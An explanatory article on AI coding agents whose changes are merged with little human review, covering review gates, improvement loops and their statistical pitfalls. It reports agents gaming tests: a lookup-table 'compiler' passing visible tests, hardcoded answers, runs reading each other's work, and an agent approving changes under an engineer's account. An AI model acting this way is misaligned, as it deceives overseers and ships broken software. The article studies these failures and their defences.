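# Automatically accepted code changes: improvement loops, review gates, audit trails and reproducibility

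## What it means to accept a code change automatically

Automatic acceptance means that software accepts a change to a program without a person's approval. Most such changes now come from *coding agents*, language models that edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until they mark the task as done. For years, bots have opened, and sometimes merged, routine updates to the outside libraries that a program depends on. In 2025 and 2026, agents began to write ordinary product code faster than people could read it, and several companies began using software to approve part of it.

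### The path of a change

Programmers keep a product's code in a *repository*, which stores every version of every file. Suppose an invoice page shows the wrong month for some customers, and an engineer tells an agent to fix it. The agent works in a *working copy*, a private copy of the files where mistakes affect nobody else. It edits two lines, writes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and saves the result as a *commit*, which is a snapshot of the files with a message, an author's name and an identifier unique to that version.

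Next the agent opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes submitted for checks and approval (Meta's word is "diff"). A server builds the program and runs the automated tests, which is called continuous integration, or CI. Reviewers, who may be people or other agents, compare the old and new lines side by side and approve, object or comment. To *merge* the change (at Meta, to "land" it) is to add it to the shared code from which the team builds the product. The team can have the platform refuse a merge until the tests pass and an account other than the author's has approved. Any check that can stop a change or send it to a person is a *gate*. After the merge, customers still see the wrong month until the *release*, when the team puts a new build into service, often for a few users first, or behind a *flag*, a switch that turns new behaviour on and off without a new build.

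If the fix itself is faulty and every January invoice fails, the team can undo it in two ways. A *rollback* returns the running service to an earlier version. This helps customers at once but leaves the bad lines in the shared code, so the next release will include them again. A *revert* is a new commit that removes the bad lines from the shared code, but it doesn't help customers until the next release. In an emergency, teams often roll back first and revert afterwards.

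Real pipelines add steps to this sketch. The post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) describes the process used by the team that builds Anthropic's coding agent. The agent writes about 90% of the product's own code. Before opening a pull request, it runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first one's work. Once the pull request is open, CI runs, several agents look for bugs, and a separate pass looks for security holes. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. A *merge queue* repeats the checks with the change applied to the newest shared code, because two changes that each pass alone can fail together. Anthropic's employees use the result before the public does.

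### Three arrangements

Teams differ in who or what makes the final decision to accept a change. In the arrangement closest to older practice, an agent proposes a change and a person merges it. Meta's RACER tool normally works this way. An engineer gives it a well-defined task, such as removing dead code, and the tool writes the change in a sandbox, runs its checks, submits the diff to a developer and revises it in response to comments. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3,000 RACER diffs land each week, 59% of them without human revisions.

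A software gate can instead approve and merge changes on its own. Some RACER diffs go on to RADAR, Meta's gate for low-risk changes, which lands the qualifying ones without human review. Only the route to acceptance differs, since the agent and the code it writes are the same in both cases. Smaller companies do something similar. *Code review bottlenecks*, from Assembled, describes an automated reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests for the company's customer-support software.

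An unattended loop keeps any edit that scores better, without anyone approving it. For example, an engineer might leave an agent overnight with an image compression program, a folder of test pictures and a timer. The agent tries an edit, times the program, and keeps the edit only if the program ran faster and the tests still pass. By morning the working copy may hold thirty edits that no person has read, though none has reached the product yet. If the engineer bundles them into one pull request, a colleague can still refuse it, but has to judge all thirty at once, and the only recorded reason for each is a shorter running time. If an automated gate accepts the bundle instead, no person approves the edits at any point before they reach the product.

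### Why volume pushed companies along

The pressure is clearest in Meta's figures. Adams and colleagues report that in one year, the significant lines of code in the average diff landed by a person rose by 105.9%, and the number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise in the number of diffs. If both averages describe roughly the same diffs, the average developer sent out about three times as many lines as a year before (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

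Anthropic's growth was steeper. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day "as of September". The company's chart, as described in Willison's (2026) blog note of the same title, shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September, so 30,000 looks more like a peak than a monthly average. Even 17,000 would be nearly seven times the May figure. The trend also extends beyond AI companies. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, counted 110 million pull requests started by agents in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

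GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* sets out a ten-minute routine for reviewing a single agent pull request. At that rate, reviewing 2,500 changes a day would take about 52 people working eight hours each on nothing else, and 30,000 changes would take 625. Many changes need less time and some need far more, but the review work grows with the agents' output while the number of reviewers stays about the same.

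Assembled reports that after its automated reviewer took over low-risk approvals, merged pull requests rose to 2.4 times their level before the company used agents. Large pull requests rose 3.5-fold, although the reviewer generally did not approve those. Engineers may have spent the time they saved on large changes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that effect from better models or a busier quarter. The volume of changes explains why human review became so time-consuming, but not whether the substitutes for it work well. The companies that describe this pressure on reviewers also have a stake in the solution. Anthropic and GitHub sell coding agents, and Meta built the gate it was evaluating.

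### How often no second person looks

Public GitHub data gives a rough idea of how often coding agents' changes are merged without human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an index of agents' public output, sampled 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer. In a second sample of 268 from July and August, the share was 54.5%. Because the samples are small, each of these figures could be off by about six percentage points either way. Review rates differed widely between tools. In the later sample, people reviewed 79.5% of GitHub Copilot's changes, 44.4% of Claude Code's and 32% of those by OpenAI's Codex. That sample also added ZCode, whose changes had a human reviewer only 13.3% of the time, so part of the rise may come from a different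 mix of agents.

The definition of a reviewer matters more than the sampling error. Amplifying counts someone as a reviewer only if they are not the author and left a review on GitHub. It therefore doesn't count an engineer who starts an agent from their own account, reads every line it wrote and then merges, or a colleague who went through the change in a call or a chat channel. It also excludes private repositories, where most companies keep their products.

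*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether oversight of agents looks strong or weak depends on whether the engineer who launched the agent counts as an independent check or as an author reading their own work. The study covers more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 public repositories, up to February 2026. Among merged agent pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% or so for human-written ones. But averaged over projects and over the whole period, the pull request's own author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agent pull requests, against 21.5% of human ones. A person other than the author took part in about 25% of agent pull requests and 48% of human ones. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting the engineer defensible.

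Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, mostly from mid-2025. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, and 58.8% of the rest had comments only from AI reviewers. But much of this lack of human review seems to reflect the habits of particular repositories. In repositories where both agents and people contributed, 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's had some human review, as calculated from the paper's counts.

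| Source | Pull requests counted | What counts as unreviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | 230 merged, May–June 2026 | No human reviewer besides the author | 44.3% |
| Amplifying | 268 merged, July–August 2026 | No human reviewer besides the author | 54.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, February 2026 | No human review, the author's included | about 12% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, average per project over the whole period | No human besides the author | about 75% |
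| Duma and colleagues | 33,596, merged or not, mostly mid-2025 | No review by person or machine | 61.4% |

The rates range from 12% to 75%, so no single number can summarize them. They don't support a confident claim about a trend either, since Agarwal and colleagues' series falls until February and Amplifying's two samples rise after May. Some projects hold agents to a stricter standard than people. In five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers, where nearly all the agent work came from a tool named Devin, maintainers merged 12% of the agent pull requests that no third party had approved, compared with 61% of the unapproved human ones.

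All these studies identify agents' changes from traces such as account names, branch names and signature lines. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of the files that configure servers and networks, separates 27,842 "silent" agent pull requests from 10,779 that disclosed the agent. If other kinds of code are similar, a sample built on disclosure misses more than two thirds of agent pull requests. Mistakenly crediting an agent with a change is rarer. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) manually checked 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents and found that the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9%.

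The evidence in *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) suggests that when an agent's pull request was merged without a review, a person had usually merged it. The paper reconstructed 29,585 agent pull requests, again mostly from mid-2025, and found that an automated account had carried out only 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. A person had reviewed the change beforehand in 33 of those 54. Amplifying, by contrast, interprets a high merge rate with little review as a sign that agents merge their own work.

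That conclusion also assumes that actions taken through a person's account were taken by that person, which was no longer a safe assumption by autumn 2026. Adam Manji, technical lead at a London fintech startup, ran many agent sessions through his own GitHub login. After the company began to enforce a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change, 263 changes reached its main branch within two weeks, not counting those from bots, and all of them satisfied the rule. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) established from saved transcripts that for 71 of these changes, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted under his name. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. Manji notes that GitHub's own reviewing agent can now also give approvals that count towards a required total. Public records can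 therefore understate human review, because they miss what people read outside the platform, and can also overstate it when they attribute agents' actions to people.

Whether a change has a recorded approval is weak evidence of whether anyone examined it. For the invoice repair, or for thirty edits that a loop kept overnight, it is more useful to ask three other questions. Can an engineer reproduce the change by running the same steps again? Can an outsider trace it to whoever or whatever wrote, tested and approved it? Did a person, a test or another model check it well enough to notice if the month was still wrong?

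## How an improvement loop proposes, tests and keeps changes

The overnight run on the image compression program was an *improvement loop*, in which a fixed rule decides whether each of the agent's edits stays. Many recent loops copy a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. The project, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), gives an agent the training code of a small language model and a single graphics processor (GPU), and leaves the agent to experiment overnight.

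The loop has three main files. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation, the fixed constants and the evaluation, and the agent must not change it. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, about 630 lines according to the site Garry's List, and the agent may rewrite any of it. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English, and only the person edits it. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on, so lower is better.

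The loop then runs as follows:

1. Read the log of earlier experiments and the current best version of the code.
2. Make one change.
3. Commit it, so that the result belongs to an exact version of the files.
4. Run the fixed evaluation. In autoresearch, this means training for five minutes and then computing the score.
5. If the score beats the best so far, keep the commit. Otherwise, reset the files to the version before it.
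6. Log what the change was and how it scored, including failures.
7. Go back to step 1, until somebody stops the loop.

Step 5 is the *acceptance rule*, the test that a change must pass to be kept. If an experiment crashes, the agent tries a few repairs and then gives up on the idea, according to the notes *karpathy/autoresearch*. Five-minute runs allow about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. The time limit also makes very different changes comparable, because a larger model needs more computation but gets the same five minutes. However, the winning version is the best one for that particular GPU, and scores can't be compared across different hardware.

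The log affects what the agent tries next. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran loops of this kind for 1,197 trials, with several agents sharing one log, and the loops kept 45 changes. On one task, they also ran 200 trials in which the agents knew the best score so far but had no account of earlier trials. Those agents found 3 improvements, compared with 16 in the first 200 trials with the log. They also broke the evaluation's time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% with the log, because they could not learn how close the current version already was to that limit. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the exact ratio of improvements means little, but the time-limit figures make the reason for the gap fairly clear.

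Automatic tuning is much older than these improvement loops. Fortune (2026) reports the complaint that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that search for good model designs and settings. Those methods mostly choose the next variation at random or by evolutionary rules. In autoresearch, a language model chooses it after reading the code and the results so far. This makes the proposals better informed, but the rule for keeping them is still very simple.

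### One current version, or many

A *greedy* loop keeps one current version and replaces it only with a better one, so it can't accept a temporary loss for a later gain. *Tree search* saves many versions and can return to an older one to try different changes.

So far, more complex search methods have helped little. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six research agents the same model, the same code editor and 100 steps on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, then measured each agent's best version on data the agent had never seen. The best tree search improved on the starting code by an average of 0.193, where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best possible score. Autoresearch improved on it by 0.192. A tree search with a stronger theoretical basis came last. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) found that simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse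 version on purpose, brought no benefit on a few tuning tasks and needed two to three times as many evaluations.

In FML-bench, greedy search did best on tasks where small edits often helped and stalled where most edits failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that searches greedily until progress stops and then branches out. This agent beat both leaders. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) proposes another compromise, which runs and restarts several greedy chains in parallel and gives the more promising ones more of the evaluations.

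### A loop that improved a testing tool

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) applied Karpathy's template to a tool of the same name for coding agents. The tool gives an agent a short instruction file and a map of which tests exercise which source files, so that the agent can run the relevant tests before submitting a fix. In each round of the loop, Claude Code made one change to the tool's files. If the tool's unit tests failed, the loop undid the change. Otherwise, a smaller model used the new version to attempt real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, and the loop compared the share the model resolved with the best share so far.

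The loop accepted 4 of 15 changes, and the reported share of issues resolved rose from 12% to 60%. The first accepted change cut the instruction file from 107 lines to 20 and raised the share to 50%. The second added 10 points. The other two left the share at 60%, but the loop accepted them because its rule keeps ties to leave room for exploration, whereas Autoresearch discards ties.

The rise from 12% to 60% is less reliable than it looks. According to the paper, the loop scored each version on ten issues, but a score of 12% is impossible with ten issues. It would fit three out of 25, so the starting figure probably comes from a different set than the final one. On ten issues, the step from 50% to 60% is one more resolved issue. The same agent resolved 24% without TDAD, more than with the starting version, so the first edit seems largely to have repaired a harmful instruction file.

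Alonso and colleagues also tested the finished tool on 25 issues that the loop had not used. The number the agent solved rose from six (24%) to eight (32%). It solved four issues that it had failed before and failed two that it had solved before. If each of these six changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 69% of the time.

TDAD used a small sample but protected its score well. The evaluation script was read-only, and the loop verified its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Ning and colleagues put the scorer outside the code that the agents could edit. On a speed task, for example, a separate script measured the time. These measures stop an agent from changing its own score, but not from memorising the answers. Autoresearch protects `prepare.py` only by instructing the agent not to modify it.

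### What "commit or discard" did to an agent's ideas

Most published loops run for hours or days. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one that ran for about ten weeks. A single agent redesigned an image-recognition model over roughly 150 training jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. People set the question, changed the brief at certain points and repaired breakdowns, but the agent chose every experiment. It committed a change if the result beat the current best model and reverted it otherwise.

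The agent accepted 36% of its hypotheses in the first phase, 38% in the second, 32% in the third and 12% in the last, as the image sets became harder. The first accepted change added a standard component that the starting design lacked and produced 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points gained on the first image set. By the end of the first phase, the agent had tested 29 hypotheses on a plateau, and only six had succeeded, adding an average of 0.17 points each.

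In the later phases, every hypothesis extended the current champion. The agent never went back to a discarded branch, even on long plateaus, and the workflow did not let it combine two ideas that had failed separately but might have worked together. Near the end, it accepted one new block and then tried five variations on that block, all of which failed. In its notes from this period, the agent recommended a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation.

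Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the workflow, since a commit-or-discard rule is greedy search regardless of the agent's tendencies. They place less of the blame on the agent, which kept making cautious proposals for several turns after a bold idea failed, even when the instructions allowed another bold one. Their claim about the workflow is partly true by definition, because a rule that only extends the champion can only produce extensions of it. It is harder to tell how much the rule changed the ideas themselves, because there was only one run and no other rule to compare. Part of their evidence is that the share of hypotheses that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5% to 76% between the first two phases. But at that point the team had also given the agent access to research papers and rewritten the brief to permit code changes. The increase shows that the agent responded to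 its instructions, and has little to do with the commit-or-discard rule.

The brief in the case study suggested repeating experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, but the agent never did so on its own initiative. This matters for any loop, because without repeats it's impossible to tell whether a gain like the 0.17 points typical on the plateau is real or due to chance.

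### Why "keep if better" keeps noise

Suppose that none of the agent's changes has any effect, and that each score is an independent draw from the same continuous range of possible scores. The first try then has a one in two chance of beating the baseline. The second has to beat two earlier scores and is the highest of the three with probability 1/3, and the *n*th try sets a new record with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The expected number of accepted changes after *n* tries is therefore

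1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* + 1) = H(*n* + 1) − 1,

where H(*m*) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. That gives about 2.4 acceptances in 15 tries and 4.2 in 100. A chart of the best score so far would show a few clear steps upwards, each with a plausible description from the agent, and all of them would be luck.

Autoresearch very likely produced at least one step of this kind. A commenter in simonpure's Hacker News thread pointed out that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's plot only changed the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines the model's random starting values, and there is no reason to expect 137 to be better in the next run.

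The chart shows more kept changes than pure luck would likely produce. Garry's List counts 15 from 83 experiments, and luck alone would produce about four. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, some changes from the small-model runs also carried over to a model twice as deep and helped cut the time to train it to a fixed standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But we can't tell from the count which of the 15 were real improvements, so the claim in Garry's List that "Every green dot helped. Every gray dot was correctly discarded" is much too strong.

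Noise also inflates the winning version's score. If a version resolves half of all possible tasks, its score on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(0.25/*n*), which is 10 percentage points for 25 tasks. If 15 equally good versions are scored independently on 25 tasks each, the highest score is on average about 1.74 standard errors, or 17 points, above the true value.

| Tasks in the evaluation | Standard error of one score | Apparent lead of the best of 15 equal versions |
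|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 27 points |
| 25 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 4 points |

Comparisons in real loops are somewhat less noisy than the table suggests, because the loops test every version on the same tasks. A task that is easy for both the old and new versions adds nothing to the difference between their scores, so only tasks on which the two disagree add noise. However, a coding agent's scores vary even when nothing has changed, since the same agent can fix a bug in one run and fail to fix it in the next.

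*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) has the best measurements of the effect. Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for question-sorting and arithmetic tasks, with four rewrites per round, and kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high when it selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it selected on 256. A loop that speeds up a compression program picks its winner the same way, although the task is different.

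Their proposals were also worse than the harmless changes in the calculation above. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they replaced, depending on the model and task. When most proposals do harm, a rule based on noisy measurements accepts fewer of them, but the changes it accepts may still be harmful. If a change lowers the true score by 10 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 10 points, the change passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages about 5 points.

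### What the remedies cost

An obvious remedy is to re-measure the incumbent, meaning the current best version, in every round, because its recorded score was probably lucky. This takes one extra evaluation per round and makes the logged scores more accurate, but used alone it lets many more useless changes into the code. Without re-measurement, a new version has to beat the lucky old score, so useless changes pass only about four times in 100 tries. If the loop measures both versions afresh and keeps the one that scores higher, useless changes pass about half the time.

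Hu and Tang call the effect of the high bar "lock-in". It can block real improvements as well as false ones, but it is unclear how much this hurts the final result. In the one setting where they drew new questions for every round, the final result was no better.

When the loop re-measures a change, it therefore needs to require a minimum gain, and on a small evaluation a safe minimum is large. With 25 tasks and two independent scores, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 14 points. If the loop requires a gain of twice that, 28 points, it accepts a change with no effect only about 2% of the time, but it also rejects nine out of ten changes that add 10 points. With 400 tasks the minimum falls to 7 points, and about four in five of those 10-point changes pass. Most edits to mature software add far less than 10 points, so even with 400 tasks the loop would reject most of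 them.

The error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four runs per change. An autoresearch night would then have room for 25 experiments instead of 100. A team can avoid many of the extra runs by running each change once and repeating only the promising ones. Repeats average out the randomness in training or in an agent's attempts, but the team needs more tasks to correct for the chance that the 25 chosen ones happen to suit one version.

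The last remedy is a fresh confirmation set, a group of tasks that the loop has never used for selection. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 such questions, which removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The loop can't use those 64 good tasks for selection. The set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a team that looks at the result and sends the loop back to try again has begun to select on it.

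Reporting gains honestly proved easier than selecting changes better. Hu and Tang also tested stricter acceptance rules inside the loop, including one that chose the winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole runs, none of them beat plain "keep if better". A stricter rule rejects good changes along with bad ones, and splitting the questions makes the results from each half noisier. On this evidence, extra measurement is best used on the finished version, though the result comes from small models and may not hold for agents that start with better proposals.

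### From the loop to the product

Ju (2026), in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, shows why the final check should be stricter than the loop's own. Codex and Claude Code took turns speeding up a program that finds all neighbouring points within a fixed distance, which physicists use to reconstruct particle tracks. The program had to become faster while giving exactly the same answers. The fastest version in the main run took 260 milliseconds and passed the tests. A later audit found that it added numbers in a different order, and that the resulting rounding differences changed which points near the boundary counted as neighbours. The repaired version took 268 milliseconds, which kept nearly all of the speedup.

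For the final timing, Ju ran the old and new programs in 30 pairs, in random order within each pair, so that a warm chip or a busy machine could not favour either one. The new program was faster in all 30 pairs, typically taking 300 milliseconds, including the time to move data on and off the GPU, compared with 473 for the old one. A second run of the improvement loop, from the same starting point but using different ideas, produced a version that took 207 milliseconds. That version gives exact answers on the physicists' data but can fail on denser data, which the tests did not cover.

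The engineer with thirty overnight edits to the compression program could do something similar before asking a colleague to read them. The finished version should first beat the original in repeated runs on pictures the loop never used. Then the engineer can remove the edits one at a time and drop those whose removal makes no measurable difference. This takes at least thirty more rounds of timing, but it uses machine time rather than the engineer's, and it may reduce the pull request to the five or six edits that matter.

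Companies have begun to use such loops on ordinary software. Willison (2026) describes how Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used an autoresearch plugin he released with David Cortés. The plugin stores its state in a log file that others can read afterwards.

Spotify's background agents, which the company's engineering blog described in late 2025, make routine changes across many repositories. Their loop requires each change to pass a set of checks rather than improve a score. While the agent works, it can call *verifiers*, programs that build the code, run its tests and return a short extract of any errors. The system chooses verifiers based on the contents of the repository, so a Java project gets the checks for its own build tool. The system runs all the verifiers again before opening a pull request, and doesn't open one if any of them fails. A second language model then compares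 the change with the original request. Spotify reported that this model rejected about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent had done more than the request asked for, and that the agent corrected itself in about half of the rejected sessions.

A pass mark avoids the creeping record scores of autoresearch, but repeated attempts still give a bad change more chances to pass by luck. If a judge approves one in ten bad changes, and its errors are independent, an agent with three attempts gets a bad change approved 27% of the time.

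## When the score rises and the software does not improve

More measurement can remove the noise from a score, but it can't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Suppose the agent that works overnight on the image compression program finds the folder of test pictures. It could store the compressed version of each picture inside the program and have the program return it on request. The program would be faster in every repeated run and would pass every test, but it would take as long as before to compress a customer's own pictures. Raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure is called *specification gaming*. Many researchers call it reward hacking.

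The standard defence against gamed scores is a *held-out test*, which the agent never sees and whose result never feeds back into the improvement loop. For example, if the visible test times a program on a folder of pictures, the program can score well by returning stored copies of the results. Those copies are useless for the different pictures in the held-out test, so the program does badly there.

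### Visible tests against held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, turned this comparison into a benchmark. Each of its 30 tasks asks a coding agent to write a whole program from a written specification. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run a set of visible tests, 59 per task on average, each of which checks a single feature. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select columns, join two tables and group rows, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification warns the agent that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes every test. The measure is

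gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests.

Nearly all the agents came close to the maximum visible score, so visible scores barely distinguished them. Their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the worst gap rose from 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest one tested, which dates from early 2026 or earlier, had one.

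The gap stayed above zero throughout the typical run, and the worst gaps often widened as the search went on. The search method made no consistent difference. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points whether it used tree search, a simple chain of refinements or autoresearch's rule of keeping the best version so far. Codex had its largest gap with autoresearch, and a third agent, OpenCode, had its largest with tree search.

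An earlier experiment by the same team appears to show the problem growing much faster, but it defines reward hacking too broadly. Agents sped up small routines for graphics processors, and the held-out measure was the training speed of a whole model that used the routine. The share of tasks in which the routine became faster but the training did not rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues count all of these as reward hacking, although some of the speedups may be genuine. If a routine takes up 1% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only half a percent, which ordinary variation in timing can hide.

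### Gaming or unfinished work?

At least one SpecBench program was a fake. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up each input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

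Deliberate exploits like this were rare. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, they found far more whose features worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had added. A hurried programmer with the same tests might also have left the work unfinished in this way.

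SpecBench's own comparison case shows that a gap between visible and held-out test scores is poor evidence of gaming. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that an Anthropic model wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Gaming can't explain that 14.5-point gap, because nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench's tests. Most of its failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, and its developers had relied on a test suite that contained only valid ones.

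The gap is also a bad way to choose between programs. The genuine compiler that the search threw away failed more than half of the held-out tests, yet its gap was only 10 points, smaller than that of Claude's C Compiler. A program that does nothing has a gap of zero. A team deciding whether to accept a program should look at the held-out score first, and use the gap only to judge how far to trust the visible tests next time.

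Gaming and unfinished work do the same damage after a merge, since the tests pass and the product fails, but they need different remedies. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, because the agent's score now depended on the parts working together. Extra tests widened the gap by 25 points on the C compiler and changed little on several other tasks. More visible tests don't help against a lookup table, because the agent can add more entries.

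### A loop that memorised answers, and a loop that did not

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran improvement loops on part of their own product, a Telegram bot that checks whether learners can recite the Quran from memory. Speech recognition software turns a recording into text. The program then has to identify the verses in the text, split the text by verse, and reject recordings of anything else. The test data consisted of 254 recitations and four recordings of other speech, all from real users. The score is the sum of the error rates for the three tasks, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.

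Claude Code and Codex each had three runs, starting from a program that rejected everything. Each run lasted for 30 experiments or one hour, whichever came first, and kept a change only if it improved the score. Lower scores were better, so Codex, with an average of 0.007 against Claude Code's 0.078, appeared to have done about ten times better.

The code, however, showed that all six runs had arrived at much the same method: standardise the spelling, use short word sequences to find the right chapter, and align the text with its verses. After 13 experiments, Codex was only moderately ahead. Claude Code stopped at about that point and declined to write special cases for the remaining failures, while Codex went on to write them. One of its programs mapped a particular garbled transcript directly to the right verse. Because every verse number in the data has six digits, the researchers could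 count hardcoded answers mechanically. They found 39, 19 and 41 in Codex's three programs and none in Claude Code's, though the count may include a few legitimate constants. Two of Codex's programs scored better than the answer key itself, which scored 0.008 because it had two inconsistent labels.

Codex had broken no rules. The fault was in the *harness*, meaning the code, prompts, tools and permissions around the model. The loop measured each program on the same recordings the agent was working on, and it printed the correct verse numbers after every miss.

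For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance and made four changes to the harness at once. They held out 107 of the recordings, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out set, and gave each run its own isolated copy of the files. In this study, Codex no longer hardcoded verse numbers.

| Average score (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
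|---|---|---|
| First study, all recordings visible | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings, finding and splitting verses only | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Second study, held-out recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |

Codex, the agent that memorised more, did better on unseen recordings at the core of the task, finding and splitting verses, although the researchers had expected it to do worse. This doesn't mean that memorised code works on new data, because Codex wrote these programs from scratch after the changes. Codex's lead is also uncertain. Its best program scored 0.0793, almost level with Claude Code's best at 0.0796. If the two agents were equally good, Codex would still rank at least this well in one out of five such comparisons.

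The order reverses on the full score because of a single recording. One Codex program accepted one of the two held-out recordings that were not recitation, which added 0.5 to its score. That error also inflates Codex's average drop from visible to held-out recordings, which was 0.231, compared with 0.052 for Claude Code. Without that error, Codex's drop would be about 0.065.

The best program now runs in the product behind a flag, with an automatic fallback to the old code. Its held-out score was 0.079, where lower is better, compared with 0.760 for the pipeline the team had built by hand over several months. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe this as a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old pipeline's score came from one wrongly accepted recording. The error in finding and splitting verses fell from 0.26 to 0.079, which is closer to a threefold improvement. The team also used the held-out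 scores to choose the program, so its error on new recordings is probably slightly higher than 0.079.

The study can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. In their conclusion, the researchers credit "one paragraph of disclosure", but in their analysis they rightly credit all four changes together. Hiding the correct answers could have been enough without telling the agents anything.

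Isolation became one of the four changes because the agents had found routes between runs that nobody had planned. One Codex run read a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through a shared Git database. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its permanent memory. The team discarded the contaminated runs and drew up five design rules:

1. Keep some evaluation data away from the loop, have people score the final program on it, and report the difference from the visible score.
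2. Never include correct answers in the feedback to the agent.
3. Isolate each run by giving it a fresh copy of the files with no history, not by telling the agent to stay out of other runs.
4. Check the agent's own memory and settings for information from earlier runs.
5. Report the parts of a score separately, and write down predictions before the runs.

The study shows that a carelessly designed harness can lead an agent to memorise in an ordinary product team's work, even when no one is trying to induce it. With three runs per agent on a single task, the study is too small to show that Codex generally memorises and Claude Code generally doesn't.

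### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many loops are designed to let agents share information. In the experiments by Ning and colleagues, agents with a shared log of earlier trials found more improvements than agents without one. But if one agent finds a cheat, others can also pick it up from such a log.

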